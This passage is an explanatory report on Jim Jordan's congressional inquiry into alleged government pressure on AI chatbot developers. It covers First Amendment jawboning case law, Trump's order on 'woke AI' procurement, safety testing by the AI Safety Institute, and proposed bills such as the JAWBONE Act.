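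In a letter on 23 September 2025, Google also told the committee that Biden officials had pressed it over YouTube content that didn't break its rules, and it promised to reinstate accounts banned for political speech. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Google extends olive branch to conservatives as it seeks federal contracts* (2025), suggests a commercial motive. Google called the pressure "unacceptable and wrong" but, as the legal affairs site Lawfare points out, also said it had resisted. Jordan celebrated the letter as vindication. It strengthens his case on social media, but the admission concerned videos that users had posted during the pandemic, not Gemini's answers.

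### Documents about foreign censorship

Jordan's inquiry into foreign speech laws has produced much more. When the House Judiciary Committee announced the February 2025 subpoenas to eight companies, it also asked whether the Biden administration had "aided or abetted" foreign censorship, but it did not mention AI models.

House Judiciary Committee staff published their first report, *Foreign censorship threat* (2025), on 25 July, five months after the subpoenas, and a second on 3 February 2026. According to the committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), companies' private documents showed that the Commission had pressed social media platforms in more than 100 closed meetings since 2020. The staff said the platforms changed their worldwide moderation rules as a result. The committee held a hearing on Europe the day after the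 second report, and in April it published a report on Brazil's demands that social media companies remove accounts and posts.

AI became part of this inquiry with the subpoena to OpenAI on 5 November 2025. In the accompanying letter to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, Jordan said that rules in places like the EU, Britain and Brazil could limit how Americans express themselves on "AI and other online platforms", according to Bloomberg Government. He argued that such policies tend to apply worldwide. The argument applies fairly well to chatbots, because a developer that trains one model for every country may build the strictest country's rules into everyone's answers. But that pressure would come from foreign authorities such as the EU or Brazil, so the argument wouldn't support a charge against the Biden White House.

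On 16 March 2026 Jordan wrote to ten companies already under subpoena: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Reddit, Rumble, TikTok and xAI. He reminded them to preserve and hand over their messages with foreign officials, after reports that EU staff had moved to an encrypted app and set messages to delete automatically. Jordan may have included xAI because it had bought the social network X a year earlier, rather than because of Grok.

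*Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), the House Judiciary Committee's announcement of these letters, reports that the ten companies had produced "thousands" of documents. The committee describes them as internal documents and communications with the European Commission and EU member states. Six of the ten were also among the sixteen companies that received the March 2025 letters about AI. Jordan was therefore able to obtain documents from those six, but nothing he has published from them shows that the Biden administration changed a model's output.

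## Government censorship or a company's own editorial choice

If Jordan found an email in which a Biden official asked Google to make Gemini's images more diverse, it would fill the biggest gap in his evidence, but it wouldn't by itself prove unlawful censorship. The First Amendment restrains the government and leaves private companies free to decide what they publish, even if they follow an official's suggestion. An official breaks the law by forcing the decision, so a court would ask whether Google could safely have refused.

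### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The Supreme Court set out the rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers lists of publications it considered objectionable. The commission couldn't prosecute anyone, but it asked for the sellers' "cooperation", reminded them of its duty to recommend prosecutions, and told them that the police had the lists. The Court held that this violated the First Amendment. Gabe Rottman, a lawyer at the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, recounts the case in *Testimony of Gabe Rottman* (2025), written for a Senate hearing. In his view, the question is ultimately whether the government or the private speaker makes the decision.

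The justices unanimously reaffirmed the rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it and had offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations in return. In such cases, courts often ask whether the official's tone suggested a request or an order, whether the official had regulatory power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. No single answer is decisive, and the Rhode Island commission lost even though it had no enforcement power.

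Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit over much of the same social media pressure that Jordan investigated. It threw the case out by six votes to three because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on their posts or were likely to cause more. Mike Masnick of Techdirt writes in *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* that the justices found "no evidence" that officials had crossed the line against these plaintiffs. That goes further than the ruling, which didn't decide whether the pressure was coercion. The three dissenters thought the White House had coerced Facebook.

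### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

If a developer's output policy is protected speech, the government can't rewrite it, whether to reduce bias or to restore balance. The closest Supreme Court authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks could moderate posts. The majority said a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. It also warned against letting the government change private speech to achieve its own idea of "speech nirvana".

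This reasoning only partly fits a chatbot. Its developer chooses the training data and writes the rules, but nobody at the company chooses the sentence a user reads. In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly asked whether a platform has made a human expressive choice when it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. She left the question open.

Lower courts have not gone much further. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a mother sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. Conway wrote that she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the point. Other decisions protected people rather than models. A California judge struck down a state law on election deepfakes in August 2025, which helped people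 who make satire with AI. In March 2026 another California judge temporarily blocked the Trump administration's blacklisting of Anthropic, finding it was probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. That ruling concerned Anthropic's own statements and did not settle the legal status of its model's answers.

The December 2024 report by Jordan's own staff described a developer's choices about training data and permitted prompts as protected editorial decisions. If this view is right, Google was entitled to make Gemini draw historically inaccurate soldiers, even if the result was foolish, and Jordan's complaint depends entirely on showing that the government forced Google to do so. The same view would stop a Republican administration from ordering a correction.

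### The voluntary commitments and "every lever"

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration look more like persuasion than coercion. The tone was friendly, and the text set no penalty. The commitment on bias was to do research, and it didn't name any opinion that a model should avoid. Jordan has not published a statement from any signer saying that it felt threatened.

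Jordan's case is stronger on regulatory power. The White House promised in July 2023 to use "every lever" it had, and three months later Biden's executive order made some reporting mandatory. A company deciding whether to sign had good reason to consider what the same officials might do next. But nobody has shown which answers Biden's officials wanted a developer to suppress, whereas the Rhode Island commission told booksellers which books it disliked. Evidence of a private threat to a company that hesitated to sign would change this assessment.

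The argument that a president's power over an industry makes its unenforceable promises suspect would apply equally to the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with Trump's White House in September 2026. Neither Jordan nor his main critics appear to have made that comparison in public.

### Trump's order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favour. It also requires agencies to include these terms in their contracts, and a company that breaches them may have to pay the cost of removing its model. Of the government actions in this dispute, the order comes closest to specifying both an unwelcome viewpoint and a penalty for expressing it.

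Markey wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI the same day and urged them to fight the order. He called it "patently unconstitutional" and argued that companies with large federal contracts would now have a financial reason to avoid answers "that would upset the Trump administration". His letters are a fair example of lawful persuasion, since he told the companies what he wanted without making any threats.

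The word "patently" is too strong, because the government can reply that it may choose what it buys. An agency that needs accurate historical pictures can reject a model that doesn't produce them. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it lets companies comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models.

Markey's argument is stronger when it concerns effects outside the contract. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't make groups adopt its view of prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS, because the condition reached beyond the programme it was paying for. A developer can give a federal agency a separate version of its chatbot with special instructions. But if it has to retrain the underlying model, it may find it cheaper to change the product for everyone, and the purchasing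 rule would then affect what ordinary users read.

The order is also hard to reconcile with Jordan's recommendations, because his staff wanted the federal government kept out of developers' decisions about "bias". Even if a demand for neutrality only removes a slant that someone else put there, as a supporter could argue, an official still has to decide what counts as neutral. Jordan objected to that kind of judgement when NIST made it.

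### Is Jordan jawboning too?

Some of Jordan's critics accuse him of the conduct he is investigating. Rottman made this charge in early 2023, when Jordan subpoenaed five large technology companies about social media. In *New ‘Church Committee’ could censor in its crusade against censorship*, Rottman called jawboning "an absolutely valid concern" but said the inquiry "could itself be censorial", because it intruded on moderation decisions that the First Amendment protects. He compared the inquiry to a congressional subpoena for unused footage from the CBS documentary *The Selling of the Pentagon*. CBS's president refused to hand it over, and the House eventually dropped the matter.

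Rottman suggested that a committee worried about official pressure should investigate the officials. He wrote before the AI inquiry began, but his suggestion fits it well. Any message from NIST or the White House to an AI developer should have left a copy in the government's files, and Jordan's party has controlled the executive branch since January 2025. Jordan would still need some company documents to learn how companies reacted in private, but he could have used the government's files to decide which companies to ask and what to ask about.

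Casey Newton's July 2025 Platformer article, *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, treats Jordan's AI letters as part of a conservative campaign to make chatbots friendlier to Trump. Newton discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. He repeats the error that Jordan "subpoenaed" the sixteen companies. His main example is more serious than anything in Jordan's letters. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, had threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a claim of deceptive business practices because their chatbots allegedly ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism.

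Bailey had legal power over the companies, objected to a particular answer and named a consequence. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Newton that an attorney general can't threaten a company with a consumer protection case to change how its products rank a president. Bailey had been a lead plaintiff in *Murthy*, where he accused the Biden administration of pressuring social networks.

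Jordan's March 2025 letters asked companies for documents and did not ask them to change a model. He can issue a subpoena and seek a contempt vote, but he can't fine a company or cancel its contracts. No AI company is known to have said that it changed its output policy because of the letters. On these facts, the letters are unusually broad oversight, and his critics have not supplied enough evidence to call them jawboning.

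The letters could have an effect even without meeting the legal definition. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Newton that "the formal rule doesn't matter" if companies have political reasons to appease officials. Newton adds that Jordan can publish embarrassing internal messages and use them to demand new policies. A developer that expects this may not want its engineers to write candidly about political bias, which would make the bias harder to fix.

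Google's September 2025 letter about YouTube is the best evidence that Jordan's pressure works. In Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025), Masnick quotes Google's statement that under Biden it "continued to develop and enforce its policies independently". He takes this to mean that Google refused Biden's officials and so had little to fear. Yet he points out that in the same letter Google gave Jordan's side the restored accounts it wanted.

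Masnick has long criticised attempts to regulate misinformation, so he isn't simply defending Biden. But if Google's concessions to Jordan suggest coercion because a powerful official had been pressing it, so do the policy changes Facebook made after the White House pressed it in 2021. Both companies may also have had other motives.

Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat, has mostly attacked Jordan's wider campaign over censorship. At a September 2025 hearing on European speech laws, he called the British politician Nigel Farage, a Republican witness, a "free speech impostor" and said the real danger to American freedom came from Trump. The advocacy group Public Knowledge made a similar argument about that hearing in *The Censorship Alarm Is Ringing in the Wrong Direction*. Neither discussed chatbots, and Raskin doesn't appear to have answered the March 2025 letters or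 the "censored AI" claim. Even if Republicans also censor people, that doesn't settle whether Biden's officials did.

The argument for Jordan's oversight follows from the *Murthy* ruling. The plaintiffs in that case knew that platforms had restricted their posts but couldn't trace the decisions to officials. A chatbot's users are in a worse position because they never see the answer it would have given without government pressure on the company. Only the company and the officials know what they said to each other, and a congressional committee can ask for records of those communications without first finding an injured user.

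### Bias reduction and safety testing

Few AI safety or ethics researchers have responded to Jordan by name, but their work is relevant to his claim because it shows that "bias" can mean many different things. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Fixing that fault makes the software more accurate without suppressing anyone's opinion.

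Gemini's images of soldiers came from a bias correction that made the product less accurate. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google, argued in *Time* in 2024 that the company had done too little ethics work on Gemini. She said developers who had thought through the likely uses would have treated a request for a historical scene differently from other requests. Her account of the engineering mistake is persuasive, but it doesn't fully answer Jordan, who can accept that bias reduction is sometimes useful and still object to federal officials deciding which biases to remove from a chatbot.

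Testing before release is a separate matter, although Jordan's staff put the two together. Hageman quotes their complaint that companies were "even allowing the government to inspect new AI models". The AI Safety Institute published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Its testers measured the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the Claude tests also covered how easily users could get around the model's safeguards. The institute published no scores for political opinions and had no power to block a release.

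The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the free-speech group that Lukianoff runs, warns more broadly that officials could control what models say through rules made in the name of "safety" or "alignment", the term for making a model behave as people intend. Both words are vague enough to justify the concern. An official could cite "safety" for a rule against helping someone make a nerve agent, which is easy to defend, but also for a rule against doubting a vaccine. Limiting tests to dangerous abilities and publishing the results would reduce the risk.

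The Trump administration has since adopted some of Jordan's language and kept much of the testing. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. That September the center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models. The finding is useful to buyers, but it also shows that a federal body now measures the political content of a model's answers, which the published tests of Claude and o1 under Biden did not do.

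### The bills and the next Congress

Americans who think federal officials have censored them have few ways to win damages. An 1871 law lets people sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights, but it doesn't cover most federal officials. Two bills introduced in 2023 addressed censorship by federal employees, but neither became law. Dan Bishop's Censorship Accountability Act would have let people sue federal employees for First Amendment violations. The Free Speech Protection Act, which Jordan introduced with Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, would have barred federal employees from using their positions to suppress lawful speech and set penalties for those who did.

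In July 2026 Hageman promoted her Preventing AI Censorship Act, which would let people sue officials who use AI to violate their speech rights. She describes it as addressing the government's use of AI as a censorship tool. The bill might not cover an official who privately told a developer to change a chatbot's answers, because that may not count as using AI.

A Senate bill covers that conduct more directly. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (2026) in June. It would prohibit federal agencies, officers and employees from coercing an AI provider into adding, altering or removing information that its system generates. To decide what counts as coercion, a court would consider factors including tone, regulatory authority, any mention of consequences, whether the message was private and whether the company acted against its own policies.

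The details matter for all three disputes:

- **Biden's commitments.** The bill treats merely implying that an unfavourable action is possible as coercion, so "every lever" would at least get a plaintiff's attention. The plaintiff would still have to show that officials wanted a change in content.
- **Trump's order.** The bill exempts directions about an agency's own official use of an AI system. That would protect most of the order, but not an attempt to change the version sold to the public.
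- **Jordan's letters.** The prohibition doesn't name members of Congress, and the Constitution already shields them from most lawsuits over their legislative work, including subpoenas.

The bill would also require agencies to record their messages to AI companies about the companies' output policies and submit the records to a central portal. NIST, which Jordan's staff accused of starting the pressure on AI companies, would write the standards for these records. Such records could have settled much of the argument about Biden's officials, whichever side was right.

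FIRE, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute support the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) reports that Cruz had first announced it as part of a "light-touch" framework for AI. Masnick calls it "a reasonable bill" but thinks it has little chance of passing, because it would expose Trump's officials to many lawsuits. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

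On that day Democrats take over both chambers and their subpoena powers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers plan to investigate. Its newest entries in late November were about the chipmaker Nvidia and export controls, not Biden-era pressure on chatbots. Raskin asked his colleagues on 13 November to make him chairman of the Judiciary Committee, according to Political Wire's *Raskin Asks Colleagues to Support Him as Judiciary Chair* (2026). The next chairman can decide whether to publish anything the sixteen companies sent Jordan.
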